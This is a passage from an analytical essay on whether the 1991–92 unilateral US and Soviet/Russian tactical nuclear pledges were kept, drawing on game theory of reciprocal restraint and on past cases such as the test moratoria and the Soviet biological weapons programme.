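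Sokov and Potter do not show how they calculated their total, but they start from a Soviet stockpile of almost 22,000 weapons and mention estimates that only about 2,000 were still operational in the early 2000s. That would mean a Russian cut of about 20,000, and adding the American cut brings the total past 25,000. If this reconstruction is right, they count a weapon as gone once it is retired, even if it is still in a depot waiting to be dismantled.

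The total could also be much lower than either figure. If the Soviet Union started with 7,500 warheads, the low end of the 1991 American intelligence estimate, the two countries together removed about 9,400.

The fall in the whole American stockpile is much better documented. The United States went from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994, and Koch notes that it has never cut so many in so short a time. START came into force only at the end of that period, so the United States made these cuts before the treaty required any.

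But the count includes strategic warheads, and it begins the year before Bush's speech. By Handler's figures, American tactical weapons fell by 5,495 over the full ten years, equal to just over half of the 10,413 warheads that left the stockpile in those four years. Some of those tactical weapons would have been retired even without the initiatives. Young's claim that the initiatives caused most of the drop is therefore close to the strongest claim consistent with these figures. Leaving the stockpile also did not mean that a warhead had been destroyed, since the United States was still dismantling warheads in 2003.

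### What Washington has found

The State Department reports annually on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. In June 2005 it complained that Russia had not publicly stated its progress in eliminating its nuclear artillery shells, mines, air defence warheads and weapons for land-based naval aircraft, but it did not accuse Russia of keeping them. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2017 report did not repeat the complaint.

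The 2020 edition gave the initiatives a chapter of their own and reached a harsher finding (U.S. Department of State, 2020). According to The Washington Times (2020), it was the first edition to disclose that Russia was not keeping all of its commitments. The newspaper said Russia no longer felt bound by its pledge to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces and stop making them. Its account calls for some caution because it mistakenly called the initiatives the "2010 Peaceful Nuclear Initiative" and said they concerned civilian technology.

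Since then the public reports have almost stopped covering the initiatives. The chapter on them in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) is a single paragraph that refers readers to a separate report on tactical weapons talks. The April 2024 edition and the April 2025 edition, which covers events in 2024, have no such chapter.

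The missing chapter does not mean Russia kept its pledges, because the U.S. Department of State warns in the 2025 edition that some findings appear only in its secret annexes. The Department also uses "violation" only for breaches of binding agreements, which may give the injured party a legal remedy. When a country breaks a political commitment, the strongest finding is "non-adherence", which carries no remedy.

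### Ground missiles and Belarus

The best public evidence on whether the pledges were kept now comes from estimates of Russia's forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,794 tactical warheads in March 2026. The table compares their estimates with the pledges and with what Verkhovtsev reported in 2007.

| Weapons | Promised in 1991 and 1992 | Reported by Verkhovtsev in 2007 | Estimate for March 2026 |
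|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all | All eliminated | About 232 |
| Navy | Bring ashore and destroy a third | Ashore; those for nuclear submarines cut by 30% | About 767 |
| Aircraft | Destroy half | Cut by 50% | About 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | Destroy half the air defence warheads | Cut by 60% | About 307 |

The ground forces are the clearest problem. Gorbachev promised to destroy all their nuclear warheads, so keeping even one would break the promise, however many there were at the start. Russia has replaced its SS-21 missiles, whose nuclear warheads were covered by that promise, with the Iskander, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to believe that Russia had deployed Iskanders with nuclear warheads, though they could not rule it out. The State Department has since told Congress that Russia's tactical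 stockpile includes warheads for ground-launched missiles.

A Russian official might answer that Gorbachev promised to destroy the warheads that existed in 1991, and that the Iskander missile's warheads are new. That defence fails if the pledge also covered production, as The Washington Times says it did. Public sources don't show whether Russia destroyed its old warheads and later made new ones, or never finished destroying the old ones. Thirteen years passed between Verkhovtsev's claim that Russia had destroyed them and the American finding of 2020. American intelligence may have known much earlier, but detection took a long time for everyone else.

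Russia's promise to take the weapons off its ships seems to have held better. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps warheads on any of its tactical launchers, at sea or on land. The air defence cuts may have gone well beyond what Yeltsin promised. Corin gives 1,200 air defence warheads in 2001, and the 2026 estimate, made with little confidence, is nearly 200.

Belarus is a different kind of reversal. In March 2023 Putin said that Russia had adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and had transferred Iskander launchers to Belarus. Builders have since put four layers of fencing around a Cold War nuclear depot near the town of Asipovichy and laid a railway line into it. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2023 that the warheads had all arrived, and a year later that there were "dozens" of them. But the railway that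 would most likely carry them was still unfinished in March 2026, and there was no conclusive public evidence that any warheads were there.

Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin had promised to keep tactical weapons inside Russia, and the United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries throughout. But sending warheads to Belarus would partly undo the 1992 withdrawals and contradict Russia's 2005 statement that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory.

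### The American cruise missile

The United States is also taking steps that could reverse one of its pledges. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. President Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and in December 2023 ordered the Pentagon to have it in service by September 2034.

Building the missile would not break Bush's pledge, but sending submarines on routine patrols with it would, because the pledge concerned what ships and attack submarines carry in normal circumstances. If the navy kept the warheads ashore for a crisis, it would be doing what Bush said in 1991 it might do.

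Other changes could come sooner because they would use existing weapons, which don't need a decade of development. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that, according to a Pentagon official, work on additional options for regional nuclear war would focus on "using the existing stockpile and existing platforms".

### How good are the current estimates?

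In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which "up to 2,000" were tactical. This was the first total the American government had given for Russia's arsenal in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their estimate of tactical warheads from 1,477, the figure the Congressional Research Service still gives, to 1,794. Most of the apparent growth of 317 warheads therefore comes from a change of method.

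The researchers warn that most public information about Russian tactical weapons comes from the American military, which tends to prefer high estimates, and that reports citing one another can look like independent confirmation. Schneider (2026), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy who is very critical of Russia's record on arms control, thinks instead that most Western estimates are too low, possibly by thousands of nuclear weapons. No inspection regime exists that could test his claim.

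The trend is less disputed. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted that Russia's nuclear stockpile would grow significantly over the next decade, mostly through tactical weapons. In March 2026 the State Department reported no sign so far of a large-scale increase.

### Gorbachev's unanswered proposal

Along with his own cuts, Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification, which could have prevented much of this uncertainty. The United States was not prepared to hold such talks, according to Sokov and Potter.

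Washington later became more interested in negotiating over tactical weapons, but by then Moscow had lost interest. Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 that their next round of strategic talks would take up these weapons, but the consultations ended in 2000 without result. By then Russia had the weaker conventional army and valued tactical weapons as a way to offset that weakness, much as NATO had during the Cold War. In 2005 it said it would discuss them only after the United States had removed its own from Europe. In February 2026 US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out (Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

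Even if Washington had said yes, the two sides would probably not have finished a treaty before the Soviet Union dissolved. A treaty might also have collapsed later, as the INF Treaty did in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. But negotiators would have had to define "central storage" and would probably have insisted on a declared starting number, and the definition and the number would have remained useful after the treaty ended.

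### Success or failure?

Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success because they brought deeper cuts than any treaty and the cuts did not depend on the political climate. Koch also stresses the size and speed of the reductions. But *Russia’s Arms Control Violations*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that the United States fulfilled its commitments and Russia was unwilling to fulfil its own.

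The two sides are partly judging different things. Sokov and Potter, and Koch, mainly count weapons, and Russia now has far fewer. Even if it has 3,000 more tactical warheads than Kristensen and colleagues estimate, it has fewer than 5,000, compared with at least 12,000 in 1991 on most estimates. The critics ask whether Russia kept its pledges, and it now appears not to have kept the one on ground forces.

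Sokov and Potter wrote before the 2020 finding and the building work in Belarus, and their claim that politics had not affected the cuts looks weaker today. It still holds for the total size of Russia's tactical arsenal. Russia has fought a major war in Ukraine for more than four years, repeatedly made nuclear threats and lost much of its conventional strength. These all gave it reasons to rebuild that arsenal, but it has not done so on a large scale so far. The pledges probably explain little of this, since Russia said as early as 2004 that they did not bind it.

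## When does one side's restraint lead a rival to match it?

Gorbachev was free to ignore Bush's speech, and each government was later free to drop its pledges. Social scientists had been asking since the late 1950s why an enemy in that position would ever hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling described something very like the exchange of 1991 in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960. He thought arms control might take the form of "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", which one side keeps up only as long as the other does something comparable.

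In tacit bargaining, rivals reach an understanding through their actions, helped by hints and public statements, without agreeing on a written text. When Schelling wrote about it, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything or letting in inspectors. He thought each held back partly because it expected that if it resumed, the other would too. The Soviet Union did resume testing in 1961, and the United States followed.

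He did not think it required trust. Both sides wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm, and neither gained from paying for weapons that cancelled each other out. He argued that open distrust might even help, because governments that pretend to trust each other may find it harder to see where their interests overlap.

But if rivals never write a limit down, both must be able to recognise it. Schelling therefore expected simple, all-or-nothing limits to last longer than detailed ones. Two armies fighting a limited war are far more likely to settle on using no nuclear weapons than on using only small ones. Likewise, a halt to all tests is more likely to last than one in which each side picks the sizes, altitudes and sites it will still allow itself. The two sides probably won't pick the same ones, or agree that different ones are equivalent. However, a simple limit may happen to favour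 one side.

The 1991 initiatives included a simple promise to destroy every nuclear artillery shell, as well as less simple ones, such as Yeltsin's to cut fractions of an undeclared total and Gorbachev's to move weapons to "central storage."

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea into a procedure he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He thought the superpowers were stuck because each was waiting for the other to concede first. He proposed that one of them announce a series of conciliatory steps and invite the other to respond, which would start "an arms race in reverse". Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes Mulford Sibley's point that the arms race itself had grown out of a series of unilateral acts, without negotiation.

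Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Seattle magazine, quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book. The table puts them beside what Bush did.

| Osgood's rule | Bush in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates | Announced his largest tactical cuts at the start |
| Vary the steps (cultural, scientific, economic, legal) and the places | Varied the weapons and regions, but kept to nuclear matters |
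| Keep the rival from predicting a step before its announcement | Drafted the package in secret and told Gorbachev on the day |
| Sincerely intend to reduce tension | Finished the withdrawals by mid-1992 |
| Announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response | Did so on television |
| Keep going for a considerable time, even without a response | Hardly had to, because Gorbachev answered in eight days |

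Sarah Bidgood names Bush, along with Kennedy, as a president who used GRIT. Bush's speech fits the rules on surprise, publicity and invitation, but not the rule that steps be graduated. Osgood wanted a government to start with little at stake while it found out whether its rival would respond. Bush could start on a large scale because he had little to lose if the Soviet Union did not respond.

### Tit-for-tat and the laboratory

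Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do badly if both defect. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It therefore never defects first, retaliates once for each defection, and resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does.

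Tit-for-tat is better at maintaining cooperation than at starting it. If two players are already racing and each copies the other's last move, they will keep racing. To end the race, one of them has to hold back before the other has given it any reason to, and Osgood's initiatives are designed to do this. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between states and reached much the same view. The policy that generally worked was to return like for like and to use unilateral gestures to escape from mutual hostility.

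Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT in the laboratory. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of its intentions, announced specific choices in advance and retaliated somewhat when exploited. Other players faced an opponent that used its announcements to deceive, one that played tit-for-tat without announcements, or one that cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with the GRIT opponent. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated steadily and announced nothing, and the difference in players' cooperation disappeared towards the end.

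The second experiment is more useful for judging Bush's approach. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Each played a programmed opponent that cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or complete cooperation for the next ten. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, and not to complete cooperation, which is the nearest laboratory equivalent to disarming and hoping the rival follows.

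In the 1978 experiment the GRIT opponent talked and the tit-for-tat opponent did not, so the talking might have explained the whole difference between them. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested strategy and communication separately. Betz had 80 people play a six-choice version of the game, which he described to them as an arms race, against GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT did better than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication did best of all. Communication helped, but it did not account for all of GRIT's advantage, because tit-for-tat with communication still did worse than GRIT with communication.

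These players were in a very different position from governments. In games of this kind, each player learns the other's move after every round, so nobody can cheat in secret for a year. The players risked little and had no army or legislature to persuade. Their opponent was a program that followed its strategy perfectly, which no government does. The finding about groups is somewhat more relevant, because officials also decide in groups, but 32 groups in Ohio are weak evidence of how a general staff would behave.

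### When is it worth moving first?

A simple calculation shows what a government has to believe before it restrains itself. According to the political scientist James Fearon, the repeated prisoner's dilemma became a common model of arms races after the Second World War. The payoffs below are Axelrod's, and each round represents a month. The ranking of the payoffs reflects the logic of an arms race, but their sizes do not, so the exact results are only illustrative.

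| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 each | You get 0, rival gets 5 |
| **You race** | You get 5, rival gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose both sides are racing and one considers holding back. If it carries on racing, it gets 1. If it holds back, it gets 3 when the rival matches it and 0 when the rival doesn't. With a chance *p* of a match, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, so it pays when *p* is greater than

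(1 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1/3.

That treats the decision as a single bet. A government that can go back to racing next month risks much less, because an unanswered step leaves it worse off for only one month, while a matched step may benefit it for years. Let *d* be the weight it puts on next month relative to this one. If a match would last, and the government would resume racing after one unanswered month, moving first is the better choice when *p* exceeds (1 − *d*) / (3 − *d*). With *d* = 0.95 the chance needed is only about 2 percent, and with *d* = 0.80 it is about 9 percent. This is a good argument for Osgood's small first steps, provided a month of holding back alone does no lasting harm.

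American officials in 1991 judged most of their cuts worth making whatever Moscow did. In the model, this means that holding back alone is worth at least 1, so they did not need even a 2 percent chance that Moscow would match the cuts. Inviting Gorbachev to match them could only add to the gain.

### How long can cheating go unseen?

The rival's choice is harder to explain because in any single month it does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. It will match a step, and keep matching it, only if the later losses from cheating would outweigh the immediate gain.

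Suppose both sides are holding back and one begins to race in secret. It gets 5 a month for *k* months, where *k* is the detection lag. Then the other side finds out and races permanently, and each gets 1 a month from then on. An honest side gets 3 a month for ever, and with each month weighted by *d* this is worth 3 / (1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth

[5(1 − *d*^*k*) + 1 × *d*^*k*] / (1 − *d*).

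Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*, which rearranges to

*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

A government deciding today must value a payoff in the month when the cheating is discovered at least half as much as the same payoff this month.

The weight *d* reflects both a government's impatience and the chance that the contest will continue. A government would have to be very impatient for impatience alone to lower *d* to 0.95 a month. But if the contest has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, perhaps because a government falls, *d* cannot be above 0.95 and the contest lasts 20 months on average. The last column of the table shows the results if secret racing yields 9 a month instead of 5.

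| Weight on next month (*d*) | Average length of the contest, if *d* is just the chance that it continues | Longest tolerable detection lag | The same, if secret racing pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 months | 68 months | 28 months |
| 0.95 | 20 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 0.90 | 10 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.80 | 5 months | 3 months | 1 month |

With the original payoffs, restraint can survive a delay in detecting cheating of up to roughly two thirds of the time the rivals expect the contest to last. If two governments thought one of them would build a decisive AI system within a couple of years, they would need to detect each other's cheating in not much more than a year, and faster if the gain from cheating was large.

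Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the rival responds to cheating by racing permanently, the harshest response available. A side that expects to be forgiven after a while is less deterred. The model also assumes that the cheater's advantage ends on the day it is discovered. If secret work instead leaves the cheater with a lead worth 3 a month from then on, no detection lag is short enough to deter it, because it does no worse after being caught than if it had stayed honest. This can happen when the detection lag is longer than the breakout time.

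The 1991 pledges did not depend much on this kind of threat. The United States did not resume making nuclear artillery shells even after finding that Russia was not keeping its pledge on ground-force warheads. Most of the cuts lasted anyway. The most likely reason is that neither army wanted the old weapons enough for secret cheating to have a payoff anywhere near 5.

Governments can also shorten the detection lag by opening a site to visitors, and lower the reward for cheating by limiting something that is of little use in secret. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asks, among other questions, how states can alter their circumstances to make cooperation possible where nobody can enforce an agreement.

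### Cheap steps and costly ones

A rival also has to decide whether the first mover is sincere. In work published in 2000 and 2005, the political scientist Andrew Kydd used the idea of costly signals to explain how distrustful states reassure one another.

Suppose, with the same payoffs, that the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the first mover sincerely wants mutual restraint. If the rival matches the step, it gets 3 from a sincere partner and 0 from a cheat. If it races, the exchange soon collapses and it gets 1. Leaving aside the brief gain from exploiting the opening step, matching has an expected payoff of 0.9, slightly less than racing. The rival would have to put the chance of sincerity above one-third for matching to be the better choice.

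If a cheat would take a step as readily as a sincere government would, the rival should still put the chance that the other side is sincere at 30 percent. But if every sincere government would take the step and only one cheat in three would, the rival should raise its estimate to about 56 percent, which is enough for it to match the restraint.

Unfortunately, what makes a step convincing usually makes it dangerous. If the payoff from holding back alone is −3 instead of 0, because the first mover has given up something it badly needs, the chance of a match must exceed (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or two thirds, for the step to be worth taking. A step that gives up nothing needs no minimum chance but may persuade nobody. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes Osgood's answer, which is that each step should be small and reversible enough to keep the country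 safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These conditions are sensible, but there may be no step that meets both, especially early on, when suspicion is greatest.

The best solution is to find steps that disadvantage a cheat much more than a sincere government. Schelling's preferred policy fits this description, although he didn't present it as a signal. He wanted both sides to build nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and wait out a crisis, but were not especially good at striking first. A government gives up little by doing this unless it is planning to strike first, in which case it gives up the capability it needs most.

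Bush gave up little by making his cuts, so on this theory Gorbachev should have learned little from them about American intentions, but he had other reasons to respond. Much of the reassurance had also come earlier, from the Soviet side. Kydd's examples of costly signals include the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's decision not to prevent the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. By 1991 Bush therefore already had good evidence about Gorbachev's intentions.

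### Misreading, opposition and exploitation

Schelling knew that a rival might misread even a well-meant step. The United States might put more of its missiles on submarines because they were less vulnerable there, which reduced the pressure to fire them early, but the Soviet Union might see only a build-up. Some people are also more likely than others to suspect a trick. In the 1983 experiment, the competitors thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did.

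Schelling argued that a government should first be clear about its own motives, then give the same explanation when defending its budget at home as it gives abroad. Osgood relied on public announcements and persistence. Tit-for-tat handles misunderstandings badly because one misread move can set off a long exchange of retaliation. Axelrod and others later suggested overlooking an occasional offence, but this also lets a real cheat go unpunished for longer.

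Schelling also pointed out that a country that doesn't know its enemy's strength may assume the worst and build too many weapons. A country can therefore gain by revealing its true numbers to its enemy, even though it gives up the chance to bluff. Moscow never disclosed how many tactical weapons it had.

He was more candid about domestic opponents and had fewer answers to them. He thought it was too much to expect the defence bureaucracy, the foreign service and a divided Congress to produce one coherent policy and convey it accurately to a suspicious enemy, but still "worth trying". Success can also cause trouble at home. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought that after Kennedy's 1963 test suspension the Soviet Union put pressure on Washington by offering initiatives of its own. The administration had to respond or spoil the mood, and it feared losing control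 of the process.

The magazine concluded that only sustained public pressure could keep such an exchange going. Bush did nearly the opposite by working in secret. This was quicker, but Congress had no part in the pledge and has since ordered a new nuclear missile for the navy.

A rival may also accept a concession without matching it. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue* blames Russia's broken promises under the 1991 initiatives and its violation of the INF Treaty for a build-up of shorter-range nuclear forces that the West cannot currently match. But the United States had given up weapons its commanders could spare, so Russia gained little from the American cuts.

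Osgood and Schelling both would have a state stop its restraint if the rival exploited it. Schelling's unilateral action continues only while the other side matches it, and Osgood's initiator takes greater risks only as the rival responds. The GRIT opponent in the 1978 experiment also retaliated when players exploited it. Bidgood notes that when Osgood expanded his rules to ten in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover from a rival that defects. Stopping protects the first mover better when its earlier steps are easy to reverse. A navy can put stored warheads back on its ships, but an army that has destroyed its shells has to make new ones, even though destroying them is what convinces the rival.

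Each successful round of GRIT leads to a larger one, but nothing in GRIT, including these safeguards, ensures that a rival that behaved well over small stakes will do so over large ones. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood cites, raised this problem. It also appears in the detection-lag table, where, with *d* at 0.95, raising the reward for secret racing from 5 to 9 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 13 months to 5. A rival that honestly matched all the early steps may therefore still gain by cheating on the last one.

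## How have other unilateral pledges between rivals fared?

Governments have tried something like Osgood's procedure several times with real weapons. Useful points of comparison are what one side gave up, whether its rival matched it, whether either could see the other cheating, how long the restraint lasted and how it ended. Nuclear testing has the longest record because Washington and Moscow have repeatedly tried to stop it.

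### The test moratorium of 1958

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. They went ahead with tests they had already planned, so the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The deadline set off a rush of tests, including more than 30 by the United States in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November, after the deadline. Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its promise, but he kept to it. None of the three countries then tested for almost three years.

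The arrangement was loose even for unilateral pledges. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American promise lapse, saying only that he would give notice before resuming tests. Moscow said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow treated this as a Western test.

Nobody had defined what counted as a test, either. During the moratorium, Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, carried out about 35 small experiments in which the nuclear material released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The US government did not count them as tests and kept them secret.

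Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that they would test again that autumn. He announced the decision publicly on 30 August, and the first explosion followed two days later. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

Khrushchev announced his return to testing before he began, so strictly speaking he had not cheated. But he had prepared in secret, and the United States had not stayed equally ready. It carried out a small underground test within two weeks but could not begin an atmospheric test series until April 1962. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said the country had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

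### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

Kennedy offered such a pledge 15 months later. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This pledge, by contrast, hardly needed inspectors, because aircraft can collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, whereas a small underground test can look like an earthquake.

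Kennedy said his declaration was no substitute for a treaty, and in the same speech he announced new talks in Moscow. The two sides had been stuck on how many inspections of suspicious underground events to allow. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In early July Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and entered into force on 10 October. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

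Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that these months were a partial test of the theory behind GRIT. He traced a series of small exchanges after the speech. Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington dropped its objection to restoring Hungary's full standing at the UN. Khrushchev said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two sides then agreed on a hotline, the test ban and a large sale of American wheat. The sequence broadly fits the theory, since one side moved first, the other reciprocated, and the steps grew.

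The episode is weaker evidence for Osgood's scheme than it looks. Both countries had finished large test series in late 1962 and were in no hurry to begin again, and the Soviet Union was already moving from bombers to missiles. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both leaders a reason to want calmer relations, regardless of Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China as well, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that July for talks that failed. Any of these could have produced a treaty that summer. The speech probably affected the timing, and it gave Khrushchev something he could respond to without appearing to back down. Etzioni himself noted that most of the early steps required little sacrifice, so the episode is least useful for judging the hardest part of Osgood's scheme, in which the steps require much more.

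### Gorbachev's unmatched halt

Gorbachev tried the same approach with all nuclear tests, including underground ones, starting on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to halt testing until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. It did not, but he extended the halt several times anyway, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

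The Reagan administration said it needed testing to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. It also doubted that it could verify a ban. In the summer of 1986, Gorbachev's government responded to the doubts about verification by letting American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This did little to settle the matter for the administration, because it still said it needed to test.

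In December 1986 the Soviet Union said it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, ending its moratorium after a little under 19 months. Koch's case study instead dates the end of the moratorium to October 1987.

The halt still had some effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year. The measure never became law, but Congress enacted a similar one six years later.

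### The testing pauses since 1990

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to testing, which American officials declined to join. Within a year Congress overruled them by passing a law that imposed a nine-month pause. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992, and Bush reluctantly signed the law days later. President Bill Clinton then extended the pause.

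Matching was slow and uneven. France paused in 1992, carried out six tests in 1995 and early 1996 despite worldwide protests, and then stopped for good. China kept testing until July 1996. That September, governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) for signature. It bans every nuclear explosion but has never entered into force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States and China. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

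So the restraint of the five oldest nuclear powers still rests partly on their own declarations, although the treaty has given them a common definition of a banned test and a monitoring network. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), all five understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the network works better than the treaty's negotiators expected. But it cannot reliably detect very small explosions, and nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

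Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association notes that the available seismic data are inconclusive. If the accusation is right, more than five years passed between the breach and its public disclosure, though American intelligence may have known sooner. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such tests.

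President Donald Trump had already threatened to respond in kind. In autumn 2025 he ordered the "Department of War", his name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that both Russia and China deny having tested.

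By October 2026 the United States had not carried out its threat to resume nuclear testing, and it has a selfish reason not to. It has conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and has spent decades using the results to build computer models. Experts told Losey (2025) that other countries would follow an American return to testing and use the chance to catch up. An open return to testing might therefore leave the United States worse off than continued restraint, even before counting the diplomatic damage. This makes the current pause much more stable than the one of 1958, when each side still had a great deal to learn from further tests.

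Governments could resolve the low-yield dispute fairly easily if they wanted to. In 2005, non-governmental experts proposed that the nuclear powers voluntarily adopt measures at their old test sites to show that they were doing nothing forbidden there. Some governments called this premature. In April 2026, a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on testing and other subjects. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

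### Bomb material and biological weapons

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would make less enriched uranium and close four of its plutonium reactors. On 20 April he announced further cuts, and Khrushchev and the British prime minister made parallel statements. Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce uranium enrichment for weapons over several years. He called the method a "policy of mutual example".

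The United States was giving up material it did not need for its planned arsenal. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons altogether that year. Moscow's compliance is much harder to judge. Khrushchev lost power in October, the two governments had not agreed on figures or inspections, and the Soviet Union went on making weapons uranium until the late 1980s. American intelligence could estimate Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a plant extracts plutonium from reactor fuel, but enrichment leaves no comparable trace.

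President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons went much worse. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return, although he endorsed a British draft treaty. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear arms and feared that American research would show poorer states how to make them.

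The Soviet Union appeared to match Nixon's pledge when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty came into force in 1975 without any inspections. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

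Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. If so, Nixon's step failed as a signal, even though it was sincere and the United States had opened some of its former weapons laboratories to visitors. A binding treaty did no better than the pledge, because it had the same gap in verification. The United States lost less than the scale of the cheating suggests, because it had decided it did not need the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

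### Observing an unratified treaty

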